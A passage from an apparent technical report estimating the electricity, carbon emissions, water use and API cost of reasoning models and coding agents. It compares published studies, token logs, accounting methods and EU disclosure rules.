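| 1,000 and 1,000 | 2.78 Wh | 5.68 Wh | 2.0 | 9.13 Wh | 29.0 Wh | 3.2 |
| 10,000 and 1,500 | 5.52 Wh | 17.0 Wh | 3.1 | 13.8 Wh | 33.6 Wh | 2.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 uses about 20 Wh more than DeepSeek-V3 in every row, so the ratio between them falls as the visible answer gets longer. This nearly constant difference suggests that the timing data include about the same thinking time for every prompt. The ratios therefore reflect an average amount of reasoning added to answers of different lengths, not the reasoning each kind of prompt would need.

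The multipliers are more reliable than the watt-hours because the assumed hardware is the same on both sides of the ratio and cancels out. The watt-hours depend directly on the assumed batch size. Jegham and colleagues chose a batch of eight requests because most models start to respond within a second, which earlier studies associate with batches of 4 to 16. A company could achieve the same response time with larger batches by using newer chips, speculative decoding or separate machines for prefill. If 64 requests shared the server at the same speed and power, each would use an eighth as much energy.

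Slow responses can also raise the estimate for an ordinary model to nearly that of a reasoning model. GPT-4.5, which does not reason, was estimated to use 30.5 Wh for the longest task, nearly as much as DeepSeek-R1, because it was slow. Jegham and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o mini used 0.42 Wh for a short answer, the same as the larger GPT-4o, because they inferred from the smaller model's slow responses that it ran on older A100 chips.

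On the longest task, the estimate for o3 is 86 times that for the small GPT-4.1 nano. Part of this gap comes from the hardware Jegham and colleagues assumed, which was eight chips for o3 and two for GPT-4.1 nano. That difference alone more than triples the estimated power per request.

Researchers at the University of Rhode Island made a similar estimate for GPT-5 soon after its release in August 2025. The Guardian reported their estimate as about 18 Wh on average, and up to 40 Wh, for a response of about 1,000 tokens. The 18 Wh average is more than 50 times Altman's average for ChatGPT, but the two are hard to compare because Altman's covers all queries, many of them short, while the GPT-5 estimate assumes a fairly long answer and depends on a guess about the hardware.

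### Matching closed models to open ones

CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range) also bases its energy estimates on speed, but it uses measurements where Jegham and colleagues used assumptions. Sustainable AI Group, a consulting firm that Luccioni and Gamazaychikov founded after their work on AI Energy Score, released it in September 2026.

The firm first ran more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 tests with different chips, batch sizes and serving setups. It then matched each closed model to the open models that perform most like it, and used their measured power to estimate a range for the closed model's energy per token.

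This avoids assuming the same batch size for every service, but a small model in large batches and a large model in small batches can generate text equally fast while using very different amounts of energy. CLEER may also match a company's model to the wrong open models if the company's software is better than the software on the open models' servers.

Sustainable AI Group uses a different method for Gemini because outsiders cannot meter Google's own chips, which Gemini runs on. It starts from the energy use Google published for its AI chips and adjusts it using Gemini's observed speed and the chips' published power figures. The Gemini estimates are therefore not an independent check on Google's study.

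The main results are ratios:

- The choice of model can change the energy for the same task more than 30-fold.
- Larger models, such as Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol, use nearly four times as much energy on average as lighter ones such as Haiku and Terra.
- A typical session with an agent uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat with the same model.
- In about one in five comparisons between two models, the cheaper model has the higher estimated energy use.

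Anthropic's models have the highest estimates, according to Saporiti's (2026) article *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale* on the data blog of the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Saporiti adds that the October data did not cover GPT-6 or Gemini 4 Argon.

Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* gives every model the same number of tokens, so these ratios mainly compare energy per token and leave out how much each model writes. None of them is therefore a reasoning multiplier. If a larger model used four times the energy per token and wrote ten times as many tokens because it reasoned, its answer would use 40 times as much energy, but the dashboard would show a factor of four.

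The dashboard's absolute figures also depend on its settings. Its default PUE is 1.45, an average for American data centres, while Google reports 1.09 for its own. Using the higher value raises an estimate by a third, although users can change the setting. Trellis notes that the dashboard is free but companies can pay to build its figures into their carbon accounts, so the firm behind it has a commercial interest in the method. The firm has published its data and says it will replace its estimates if companies release trustworthy measurements.

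### The figures side by side

The table gives energy per query, except in the last row. For Jegham and colleagues, it uses the shortest of their three tasks.

| Source and model | Figure | What it counts | Answer length | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues, Gemini | 0.24 Wh, median | Servers, idle machines, cooling | Not published | Metering of Google's fleet |
| Altman, ChatGPT | 0.34 Wh, average | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
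| Epoch AI, GPT-4o | 0.3 Wh | Servers, cooling | 500 tokens | Calculation from arithmetic |
| Oviedo and colleagues, ordinary query | 0.31 Wh, median | Servers, cooling | Median of 300 tokens | Simulation with open models |
| Oviedo and colleagues, long query | 3.91 Wh, median | Servers, cooling | Median of 5,000 tokens | Simulation with open models |
| Jegham and colleagues, GPT-4o | 0.42 Wh | Active servers, cooling | 300 tokens | Response time and assumed hardware |
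| Jegham and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.84 Wh without reasoning, 3.49 Wh with it | Active servers, cooling | 300 visible tokens | Response time and assumed hardware |
| Jegham and colleagues, o3 | 7.03 Wh | Active servers, cooling | 300 visible tokens | Response time and assumed hardware |
| University of Rhode Island, GPT-5 | About 18 Wh, average | Probably as for o3 | About 1,000 tokens | Response time and assumed hardware |
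| Sustainable AI Group, larger and lighter closed models | Ratio of nearly 4 | Servers, idle machines, cooling | The same for every model | Matching to measured open models |

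## Token logs from coding agents

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model carry out tasks on a computer, such as finding out why a test fails and fixing the problem. The model replies with a command, such as one that opens a file. The program runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. One user request can lead to dozens of calls to the model, which may reason before each step.

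The model retains nothing between calls, so the program sends the whole history each time, including the files the model has opened. The server can usually skip most of the prefill and process only the new text, because it still has the KV cache from the previous call.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves the token counts for every model call in logs on the user's computer. It counts cache reads (old text whose stored results the server reuses), cache writes (new text that the server processes and stores), uncached input, and output, which includes reasoning tokens. The logs contain no energy readings, and Anthropic publishes no figure for energy per token, so anyone who converts the counts to watt-hours has to assume one.

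### A log of 3.2 billion tokens

Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at Stripe, analysed his own use of coding agents in *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink. Between 31 May and 25 July 2026, he typed 1,138 prompts, which led to about 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that this used about 170 kWh of data-centre electricity, or 150 Wh per prompt, roughly 600 times Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for a median chat prompt.

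About 96% of the tokens were cache reads and only 0.4% were output. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much energy a cached token takes compared with a fresh input token, which the server has to process. AI companies charge about a tenth as much for cached tokens, and Hausfather used the same ratio for energy, with 1% and 25% as lower and upper bounds. The last column of the table follows from the differences between his three totals.

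| Energy of a cached token, relative to a fresh one | Total | Per prompt | Share due to cached tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 kWh | 60 Wh | about 15% |
| 10% | 170 kWh | 150 Wh | about 65% |
| 25% | 330 kWh | 290 Wh | about 80% |

Fresh and output tokens account for about 60 kWh in every row. If cached tokens took as much energy as fresh ones, the total would exceed 1,100 kWh. Hausfather also tried three published sets of conversion factors, including one from the carbon-accounting company Watershed, and all gave totals within the table's range.

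The counts are exact, but they are easy to add up wrongly. Claude Code writes a separate line for each part of a response and repeats the full token counts on every line, so adding up the lines would have overstated Hausfather's total by a factor of 2.2. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in another engineer's logs. It also found that the main agent's log undercounts jobs handed to a helper, or subagent, because it includes only the subagent's last call. For 106 such jobs, the main logs showed 6 million tokens, while the subagents' own logs showed 60 million.

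### How much energy a cached token takes

Some measurements suggest that 10% is about right or a little high. In *Long Live the Librarian!*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026) recorded GPU energy for each call by coding agents running two open Qwen3.6 models, then estimated how much each kind of token added. A cached token took 4% to 8% as much energy as a fresh one, depending on the model and chip. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) reports that reusing a stored cache takes 2% to 11% of the computation needed to process the text again. That test used a small model, and the saving grew with the length of the text.

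However, the energy used by a cached token depends on how much the model writes in that call, because the model reads the cached token again for every token it writes. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues calculate that an extra output token takes 0.20 joules after 5,000 tokens of input and 2.35 joules after 68,000, whether or not the input was cached. With caching, the longer request still took 37% as much energy as it did without.

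Vartziotis and colleagues applied a formula of this kind to ten weeks of one engineer's work, almost a billion tokens. The token mix was nearly the same as Hausfather's, with 94.8% cache reads and 0.37% output. Their formula gave 248 kWh, with a range of 105 to 585 kWh depending on the assumed model sizes. EcoLogits, a widely used calculator that does not count input tokens, gave 10 kWh for the same log.

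A timing test supports the idea behind the formula. On three open models, the time per output token grew almost linearly with the length of the text. Caching did not affect this time on the two models whose cache worked properly. But Vartziotis and colleagues fitted the formula to requests with 500 tokens of input, while a typical call in the log had over 150,000. They say their figures are probably towards the high end of the plausible range. Replacing the formula's energy for reading memory with that of an H100 at full power could cut the lowest estimate from 105 to 33 kWh.

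Some agents hardly benefit from caching. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that the server could reuse up to 99% of the input in some applications, but 1% or less in research agents that rearrange or replace their context at each step.

### Why Couch's sessions used so much less

In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) estimated in January that his median Claude Code session used 41 Wh. Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh.

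Couch started from Epoch AI's estimate of 40 Wh for a query with 100,000 tokens of input and about 530 of output. He assumed that an output token takes five times as much energy as an input token, because Anthropic charges five times as much for it. This gives

**energy per million input tokens = 40 ÷ (0.1 + 5 × 0.00053) = 390 Wh**

and 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. Again following prices, he put cached tokens at a tenth of the input figure, or 39 Wh per million. He calls the result "napkin math".

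Nearly all of the gap comes from session size. Couch's median session had 24 calls and 592,439 tokens, while Hausfather's had over a hundred calls and around ten million tokens. That is 17 times as many tokens, and it used 15 times as much energy. Their daily totals are much closer, at 1.3 kWh on Couch's median day and 3.0 kWh on Hausfather's average day, because Couch ran many short sessions, often two or three at once.

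The table compares energy per million tokens of all kinds. *AI and Energy*, a blog post by another heavy user, estimates 100 kWh for nearly two billion tokens in a month. The table also includes Cho and colleagues' measurements of a single agent fixing software bugs.

| Source | Tokens | Energy | Wh per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vartziotis and colleagues, own formula | 1 billion | 248 kWh | 248 |
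| Couch, median session | 0.59 million | 41 Wh | 69 |
| Hausfather, eight weeks | 3.2 billion | 170 kWh | 53 |
| *AI and Energy*, one month | nearly 2 billion | 100 kWh | about 50 |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, EcoLogits | 1 billion | 10 kWh | 10 |
| Cho and colleagues, 27-billion-parameter model | 2.7 million | 16 Wh | 6 |
| Cho and colleagues, 35-billion-parameter mixture of experts | 2.8 million | 2.9 Wh | 1 |

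Couch and Hausfather agree closely on energy per token, but this is weak confirmation because both assumed that a cached token takes a tenth of the energy of a fresh one. Only the last two rows are measurements, and they cover just the GPU, exclude its idle power and come from models that are probably much smaller than the commercial ones. *Where Does the Energy Go?* tested another coding agent on Blackwell chips and found that GPU readings left out 44% of the machine's energy. Allowing for that would raise Cho and colleagues' 16 Wh to nearly 30 Wh.

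### Tests on the same software bugs

Personal logs mix easy and hard work, which makes it difficult to compare models or agents. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial and open models the same 500 real bugs in open-source software, taken from SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted each bug four times.

The coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a code-reasoning question answered in one step. Most of the extra tokens were input. On the same set of bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per bug than GPT-5.

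Runs of the same task differed by up to 30 times in total tokens, though the highest-token attempt of a model's four typically used about twice as many as the lowest. Accuracy rose slightly from the lowest-token attempt to the second lowest and then levelled off. In the high-token attempts, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Agents also tended to use more tokens on bugs that no model could fix, probably because they couldn't reliably tell when a bug was beyond them.

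Bai and colleagues counted tokens, not energy, and a token count alone can mislead readers about energy use. Cho and colleagues compared a single agent with HyperAgent, a system that divides the work among several agents. With the 27-billion-parameter model, HyperAgent processed fewer tokens per bug than the single agent (1.6 million compared with 2.7 million) but used twice as much energy. It wrote 35,400 output tokens, compared with the single agent's 15,400, and each took about 100 times as much energy as a fresh input token.

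### Agents that search for facts

*The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) measured much higher energy use on a different kind of task. Its agents ran Llama models on A100 chips and answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The Reflexion agent reviews its earlier attempts and tries again, while the LATS agent explores several possible next steps in parallel. The baseline was a single answer to an ordinary chatbot prompt.

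| System | Accuracy | GPU energy per query | Relative to chat with the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 8 billion parameters | – | 0.32 Wh | 1 |
| LATS, 8 billion | 80% | 22.8 Wh | 72 |
| Reflexion, 8 billion | 38% | 41.5 Wh | 131 |
| Chat, 70 billion parameters | – | 2.55 Wh | 1 |
| LATS, 70 billion | 82% | 158 Wh | 62 |
| Reflexion, 70 billion | 67% | 348 Wh | 137 |

The agent mattered as much as the model. LATS with the small model was more accurate than Reflexion with the large one and used a fifteenth of the energy. The accuracy figures come from only 50 questions.

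These multipliers are for demanding agents on a nearly idle machine. Kim and colleagues chose each agent's most accurate settings, which repeat a lot of work, and did not batch requests from different users. The agents also answered harder questions than the chatbot did.

They also tested ReAct, a simpler agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, on a busy server. With the 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU could handle 6.4 chat requests, 2.6 of the Wikipedia questions or 1.2 online shopping tasks per second. If the GPU drew the same power in all three cases, an agent task used only 2.5 to 5.3 times as much energy as a chat request.

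### What reasoning adds

Hausfather's log implies about 11,000 output tokens per prompt, or 900 per call. The per-prompt figure is not much higher than the 7,000 tokens that Qwen 3 32B averaged on one science question with reasoning on. The agent's output also includes code, commands and messages, which the log does not separate from reasoning. Reasoning alone therefore can't explain why an agent prompt appears to use so much more energy than a long reasoning answer, which Oviedo and colleagues put at about 4 Wh.

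Output's share of the energy is much less certain. At Couch's rates, output accounts for about an eighth of the energy in Hausfather's log. In Cho and colleagues' measurements of a single agent using the 27-billion-parameter model, it accounts for about 85%, although the mix of tokens is almost the same. Their server probably handled few requests at once, so each output token took more energy than it would on a busy commercial server.

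Writing and rereading are also not fully separate, because an agent that reasons for longer rereads more too. *As Expected?* (2026) found that a method for reducing agents' reasoning lowered token costs by 35% for one small model and 47% for another, though those costs are weighted by price rather than energy. Some of the output is not reasoning. When Cho and colleagues told their agents to write tersely but left the reasoning alone, output fell by 13% to 38%.

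Coding agents reread more text on each call as a session goes on. In Vartziotis and colleagues' log, the average number of cached tokens per call rose from 70,000 near the start of a session to 372,000 near the end. They calculate that starting a new session for every task would have cut energy use by up to 61%. The real saving could be much smaller, because an agent that loses useful context has to find it again. When Cho and colleagues removed older tool results from their agents' context, energy use rose by 11% to 54% and the agents fixed fewer bugs.

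**Tool calls** add text to the context and leave the GPU idle. In the Blackwell tests, the GPU's power draw fell from about 800 watts while the model was generating text to about 150 watts while a tool was running. Kim and colleagues found that GPUs were idle for up to 54.5% of the time when serving one agent. This idle time matters less on a shared server, which can process other requests during a tool call.

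**Additional agents** may repeat one another's work. The two multi-agent systems that Cho and colleagues tested used 1.5 to 2.5 times as much energy per bug as a single agent, partly because several agents read and described the same files. A helper that stored earlier searches cut energy use by 11% to 30%. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) also found that energy use generally rises with the complexity of the set-up. Hausfather's highest daily energy use, about 11 kWh, was on a day when several agents worked in parallel on a large analysis of geographical data.

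### Heavy users and larger jobs

People who publish their logs tend to be heavy users. Hausfather averaged 57 million tokens a day, weekends included, and says he uses AI tools more than most people. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* first assumed 140 million tokens for an agent doing the equivalent of an eight-hour workday, but cut this to about 10 million in response to SemiAnalysis data on real use.

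A prompt to an agent also usually asks for more work than a chat question. Software developers estimated that the SWE-bench bugs would take a person from under 15 minutes to more than four hours to fix. One of the multi-agent systems in Cho and colleagues' tests used 25 Wh of GPU energy per attempt and fixed 72% of the bugs, or 34 Wh per bug fixed. A 50-watt laptop uses that much in about 40 minutes. None of these studies measured how much human work the agents replaced, and agents also do some work that nobody would otherwise have done. Hausfather, for example, also used agents to make games with his daughter.

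## From electricity to carbon and water

Reasoning affects an answer's emissions mainly through the electricity it uses. Cooling and the grid's carbon intensity can greatly change how much carbon an answer emits and how much water it uses, but within one data centre they don't change the ratio between answers with and without reasoning. Emissions from chip manufacture and model training don't depend on the electricity supply used to generate the answer. An answer's share of manufacturing emissions rises with the time it occupies the hardware, and its share of training emissions depends on the accounting method.

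### From watt-hours to grams

Oviedo and colleagues' medians, 0.31 Wh for an ordinary answer and 3.91 Wh for a long one, already include cooling and power losses at a PUE of about 1.2. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline, Ulissi and colleagues, 2026) suggests using the world average PUE of 1.56 for an unknown provider, which would raise both medians by 30%.

Multiplying these figures by the carbon intensity of the electricity gives emissions in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts other greenhouse gases by their warming effect. The national intensities in the table are round figures from the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026). The figure for gas is the default in Sustainable AI Group's dashboard.

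| Electricity | Grams per kWh | Ordinary answer | Reasoned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 20 | 0.006 g | 0.08 g |
| Germany | 350 | 0.11 g | 1.37 g |
| Gas generators on site | 640 | 0.20 g | 2.50 g |
| Poland | 700 | 0.22 g | 2.74 g |

The American average, 341 grams, is close to Germany's. In every row the reasoned answer emits about 13 times as much as the ordinary one, but the 35-fold gap between Sweden and Poland is larger. A reasoned answer in Sweden emits less than an ordinary one in Germany. The 13-fold ratio would change only if a company ran the two kinds of answer in different places. A company could do this by sending long background jobs to a distant data centre with cleaner power, since delay matters less for them than for chat replies.

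### Which power stations count

The table uses averages, which divide a grid's total emissions by its total electricity. A marginal figure counts only the power stations that respond to extra demand. If a gas plant emitting 400 grams per kWh supplied the extra electricity in Sweden, the reasoned answer would cause 1.6 grams of emissions instead of 0.08.

Marginal figures suit questions about change, such as what would happen if millions of people turned reasoning on. Long-run marginal figures account for the power stations that companies build to meet lasting demand. Bistline and colleagues think these figures may be the most appropriate for AI, because data centres already influence those investments. However, analysts rarely use them and disagree about the method.

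Companies can also buy renewable electricity through contracts or certificates. Location-based accounting excludes these purchases and uses the carbon intensity of the local grid, while market-based accounting includes them. For 2024, Google's data centres averaged 345 grams per kWh under location-based accounting and 94 under market-based accounting. Elsworth and colleagues used only the market-based method to estimate emissions of 0.03 grams for the median Gemini prompt. The location-based factor would give about 0.09 grams. For training Llama 3.3, Meta reported location-based emissions of 11,390 tonnes and market-based emissions of zero.

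Market-based accounting also affects comparisons over time. Emissions from the electricity used for Google's median prompt fell 47-fold in a year, while the prompt's energy use fell 33-fold. The remaining factor of 1.4 came from buying clean energy and from changes in where the work ran. Bistline and colleagues mistakenly report that electricity use fell 47-fold.

They recommend publishing both market-based and location-based figures. Market-based figures reward companies for buying clean power, but a company could assign all its clean power to its reasoning models. Those models' reported emissions could then fall to almost nothing without any new clean generation.

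On-site generation further complicates the accounting because grid averages exclude it. Bistline and colleagues report that roughly 30% of planned American data-centre capacity would have its own power supply, and that natural gas would fuel nearly three-quarters of this. At 640 grams per kWh, on-site electricity is nearly as carbon-intensive as Poland's supply.

### Making the chips

Making a chip causes emissions once, and analysts usually spread them over its working life. The Green Software Foundation charges each job for the share of the hardware's life that it reserves. *Cache Your Prompt When It's Green*, a 2025 paper on carbon-aware caching, likewise makes the charge proportional to running time, and *When LLMs Slow Down* (2026) also takes account of batch size. For one answer, this gives

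**manufacturing emissions = emissions from making the hardware × answering time ÷ (hardware lifetime × batch size)**

Reasoning raises the result by lengthening the answering time and often by reducing the batch size.

Bistline and colleagues estimate the emissions from making one H100 at 164 kg, and say the rest of the server, the network and the building add 25% to 40%. Assuming 40%, a server with eight of these chips that lasts four years and is busy half the time accounts for about 0.029 grams of manufacturing emissions per second of work. The energy estimates imply that an ordinary answer takes up 0.13 seconds of a whole server's time and a reasoned one 1.6 seconds. Manufacturing therefore adds about 0.004 grams to an ordinary answer and 0.05 grams to a reasoned one.

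Hardware manufacture accounts for 3% of the combined emissions from electricity and manufacture on the German grid, but 38% on the Swedish one. Clean electricity can remove most of the extra emissions from reasoning, but not the manufacturing emissions attributed to using the hardware for longer.

The true amounts may well be higher. Of Google's figure for its median prompt, 0.010 grams comes from manufacture and the company's own fuel use, and that part alone is more than twice the estimate here for an ordinary answer. This part fell by a factor of 36 in a year, which Elsworth and colleagues attribute to fewer machine-hours per prompt. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) notes that nobody has yet compiled a reliable life-cycle inventory for GPUs.

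### A share of training

Training also causes emissions before anyone uses the model. Bistline and colleagues assume 10,000 tonnes of emissions from training and 100 trillion tokens over the model's life, which gives 0.1 kg per million tokens. At that rate, a 300-token answer would account for 0.03 grams of training emissions and a 5,000-token answer for 0.5 grams.

However, the longer answer does not cause any more training. Dividing the same total by the number of answers would give both answers an equal share, which would lower the reasoning multiplier.

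The model's lifetime token count and its training emissions are also both very uncertain. In Bistline and colleagues' worked example, training accounts for 83% of emissions if the model produces 10 trillion tokens over its life and 5% if it produces a quadrillion. The training figure of 10,000 tonnes is based on what Meta published for one Llama model and leaves out failed runs and experiments. Bistline and colleagues therefore recommend reporting training on a separate line.

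### Kilograms per million tokens

Bistline works for Watershed, which sells carbon-accounting software. He and his colleagues propose that companies report AI emissions in kilograms per million tokens, alongside electricity use. The method has three tiers, which use spending, token counts or figures from the AI provider, depending on what data a company has.

Their worked example is an imaginary financial company that spends $100,000 a year on 13.2 billion input tokens and 4.4 billion output tokens.

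| Method | Main data | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 0.134 kg per dollar, an average for data processing and hosting | 13.4 |
| Tokens, simplified | One energy figure for all tokens, average American grid | 9.1 |
| Tokens, detailed | Separate figures for input and output, regional grid | 5.4 by location, 3.7 by market |
| Provider's figures | Google's published figures as a stand-in | 4.5 by location, 3.2 by market |

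Bistline's *An open framework for AI emissions measurement* adds a fifth result for the same use, 54 tonnes, based on a benchmark that runs one request at a time. The spending method gives a high figure here because AI companies charge more per unit of electricity they use than ordinary hosting companies do. The method could give too low a figure for a cheap service on a coal-heavy grid.

The last two rows agree partly because they share a source. Bistline and colleagues derived their token factors from Google's 0.24 Wh and an assumed 500 tokens per prompt, a length Google never published. They then added cooling to a figure that already included it. About 1.8 of the 5.4 tonnes come from the assumed share of training.

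Counting tokens captures the most obvious effect of reasoning, which is longer output. The default factor for large providers is 0.96 Wh per thousand output tokens before cooling, which gives 0.29 Wh for 300 tokens and 4.8 Wh for 5,000. Companies that buy access through an API can see their reasoning token counts in their usage records.

A constant per-token factor doesn't account for the higher energy use per token in long answers. Based on Chung and colleagues' tests of Qwen 3 32B, a company that used the same factor with and without reasoning would report only about half the increase caused by reasoning. Bistline and colleagues acknowledge that their factors tend to be too low for long texts and agents.

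Counting cached tokens as fresh input would cause the opposite error, greatly overstating the energy use of coding agents. The framework allows a separate factor for cached tokens, but only if the provider publishes one.

Reporting emissions per million tokens can also hide the extra emissions from reasoning. A model that writes ten times as many tokens as another may have the same emissions per million tokens, even though its total is ten times as high. For agents, the Green Software Foundation recommends counting emissions per completed workflow, which would include every reasoning step.

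Many companies can't count the tokens used by staff with chatbot subscriptions, because vendors often show only credits or numbers of interactions. These companies have to base their estimates on spending instead. If a company pays a flat monthly fee, its estimate stays the same however much reasoning its staff use.

### Cooling water and power-station water

Many data centres evaporate water to remove heat. Power stations also use water, often to cool the steam that drives their turbines. Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres for a median prompt covers only the cooling of its data centres. To calculate it, Elsworth and colleagues multiplied the energy used by the machines, excluding the building's overhead, by 1.15 litres per kWh. At that rate, the ordinary answer would use 0.3 millilitres of water and the reasoned answer 3.7 millilitres.

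Power stations could easily add more than this. If they evaporated 3 litres per kWh, an illustrative round number, they would add 0.9 millilitres to the ordinary answer and 12 millilitres to the reasoned one. Bistline and colleagues consider power stations' water use harder to estimate than their carbon emissions, because plants that burn the same fuel can use very different amounts of water depending on cooling system and climate. Data centres that cool with air use less water on site but tend to need more electricity.

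Shaolei Ren, a co-author of an earlier study that estimated water use at 10 to 50 millilitres per medium-length GPT-3 response, objected to Google's comparison with his work. According to Digital Watch's *Google claims Gemini uses less water and energy per text prompt*, Ren said Google had compared its figure for on-site water use with his highest totals, which also include water used by power stations. PC Gamer reported that Ren and de Vries also objected to Google comparing its median with their averages.

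Mistral AI's life-cycle study, conducted with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency, has a much wider boundary that includes server manufacturing and all the electricity used. It also uses location-based accounting. A 400-token response from Mistral Large 2 accounted for 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water, about 170 times as much water as Google's median prompt.

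Model size probably explains some of the gap, since Mistral AI found that impacts grow roughly in proportion to it. If impacts also grew in proportion to response length, a 5,000-token response would account for 14 grams of CO2 equivalent and more than half a litre of water. These figures are only an extrapolation from Mistral Large 2, which is not a reasoning model.

By January 2025, after 18 months of use, the footprint of Mistral AI's model had reached 20,400 tonnes of emissions and 281,000 cubic metres of water. TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create?* reports that developing and running the model accounted for 85.5% of the emissions and 91% of the water. Mistral AI calls its study of the footprint a first approximation.

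### What the law makes companies disclose

As of late 2026, no EU rule requires separate energy, carbon or water figures for each reasoning mode. The AI Act does require companies that provide general-purpose models to document their "known or estimated energy consumption", but not carbon or manufacture, and companies give this information to regulators, not the public. According to the Green Software Foundation, the duty has applied to new models since August 2025 and will apply to older ones from August 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

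Companies can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. On its documentation form, they enter the energy used for training in megawatt-hours, or "N/A" if they lack critical information from a hardware or computing supplier. For running the model, they enter a benchmarked number of arithmetic operations instead of an energy figure. That number leaves out the memory reads that cause most of the rise in energy per token in long answers.

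Lawyers and politicians disagree about whether the code meets the Act's requirements. In October 2025, the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky complained to the EU Ombudsman that the exemption for missing data breaks the law (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). *AI, Climate, and Transparency* proposes interpreting the Act to cover the energy used to answer requests, and argues for public access to the figures.

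The Commission may yet introduce more detailed rules. A consultation that closed in May 2026 covered ways to measure the energy models consume in training and use, and a possible energy and emissions label (MLex, *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption*, 2026; Digital Watch, *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*). A label could show the effect of reasoning if the test compared complete answers in each mode, but the Commission has not settled on a method.

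Separate EU rules require operators of data centres with a power demand above 500 kW to report on their energy performance, and the European Commission publishes the results in aggregate. In September 2026 the Commission also set out a scheme that rates energy and water efficiency from A to G, according to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*. The ratings apply to whole data centres, so they cannot show how much electricity goes to reasoning. The Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) says a proposal for minimum performance standards should follow in the second quarter of 2027.

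## What reasoning costs in money

Customers rarely learn how much electricity an answer used, but developers who buy answers through an API know exactly what they paid. Reasoning can multiply the charge for a single question by about 16. The price is a poor measure of energy use, because electricity usually accounts for a very small part of the price.

### How providers bill

Providers charge different prices for fresh input, cached input and output:

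**charge = fresh input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price**

Hidden reasoning tokens count as output. On 21 November 2026, OpenAI charged $8 per million fresh input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, $0.40 per million cached input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Storing text in the cache cost another $10 per million tokens for 30 minutes or $20 for 12 hours.

The table gives the cost of 1,000 questions of 100 tokens each.

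| Model | Input and output prices per million tokens | 300-token answers | 5,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 and $40 | $12.80 | $200.80 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 and $10 | $3.20 | $50.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | $0.16 | $2.51 |

The Luna prices come from OpenAI's September price list. Luna's discounted rate was the same in both months, so the standard price has probably not changed. Claude Fable 5.2 would cost the same as GPT-6.2 Astra here. Because developers can't turn Astra's reasoning off, its 300 tokens would have to include some brief reasoning.

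In every row, the long answer costs 15.7 times as much as the short one, but the choice of model affects the cost more. A 5,000-token answer from Luna costs a fifth as much as a 300-token answer from Astra.

A long prompt reduces the multiplier. If the question comes with a 10,000-token document, Astra's short answer costs 9 cents and its long answer costs 28 cents, about 3 times as much. If the document is already in the cache, the long answer costs about 12 times as much as the short one.

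OpenAI's September price list also had higher rates for long contexts, at twice the normal price for input and 1.5 times for output. This surcharge roughly reflected the extra memory and energy that long contexts need. The November list gives only one set of rates per model.

### Why the price per token misleads

Some models use several times as many tokens as others for the same work, so Artificial Analysis also publishes a cost per task for its Intelligence Index. For each test in the index, it adds up the charges for input, cache reads, cache writes, reasoning and answers, and divides the total by the number of tasks. It then averages these costs across the tests, using each test's weight in the index.

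In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same index score and the same list prices, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra wrote 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable wrote 78,000. An average task cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable, even though Anthropic charged a quarter as much as OpenAI for cached tokens. At list prices, the output tokens cost $1.35 per task for Astra and $3.90 for Fable, and this difference accounts for more than half of the gap in total cost.

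A task can cost more even after a price cut. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic lowered its price for cached tokens from $1 to $0.25 per million, which saved about $1.40 per task. But the model wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the cost per task rose by 20%, from $3.14 to $3.76. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the company cut input and output prices by 20% for the next version. But at max effort, the cost per task roughly doubled, from $12.99 to $26.54, while the score rose from 49 to 65.

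These costs are comparable only within one version of the index. Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort appears above at $3.76 and $7.63 per task, and later at $12.99, because Artificial Analysis changed the tests.

A model can also cost less to run even when it produces more tokens. In late September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Sol used 10% to 30% more output tokens than its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, but cost 31% less per task at max effort ($0.72 against $1.05). Both models had the same output price, so the saving must have come from the input, where OpenAI had halved the price of cached tokens.

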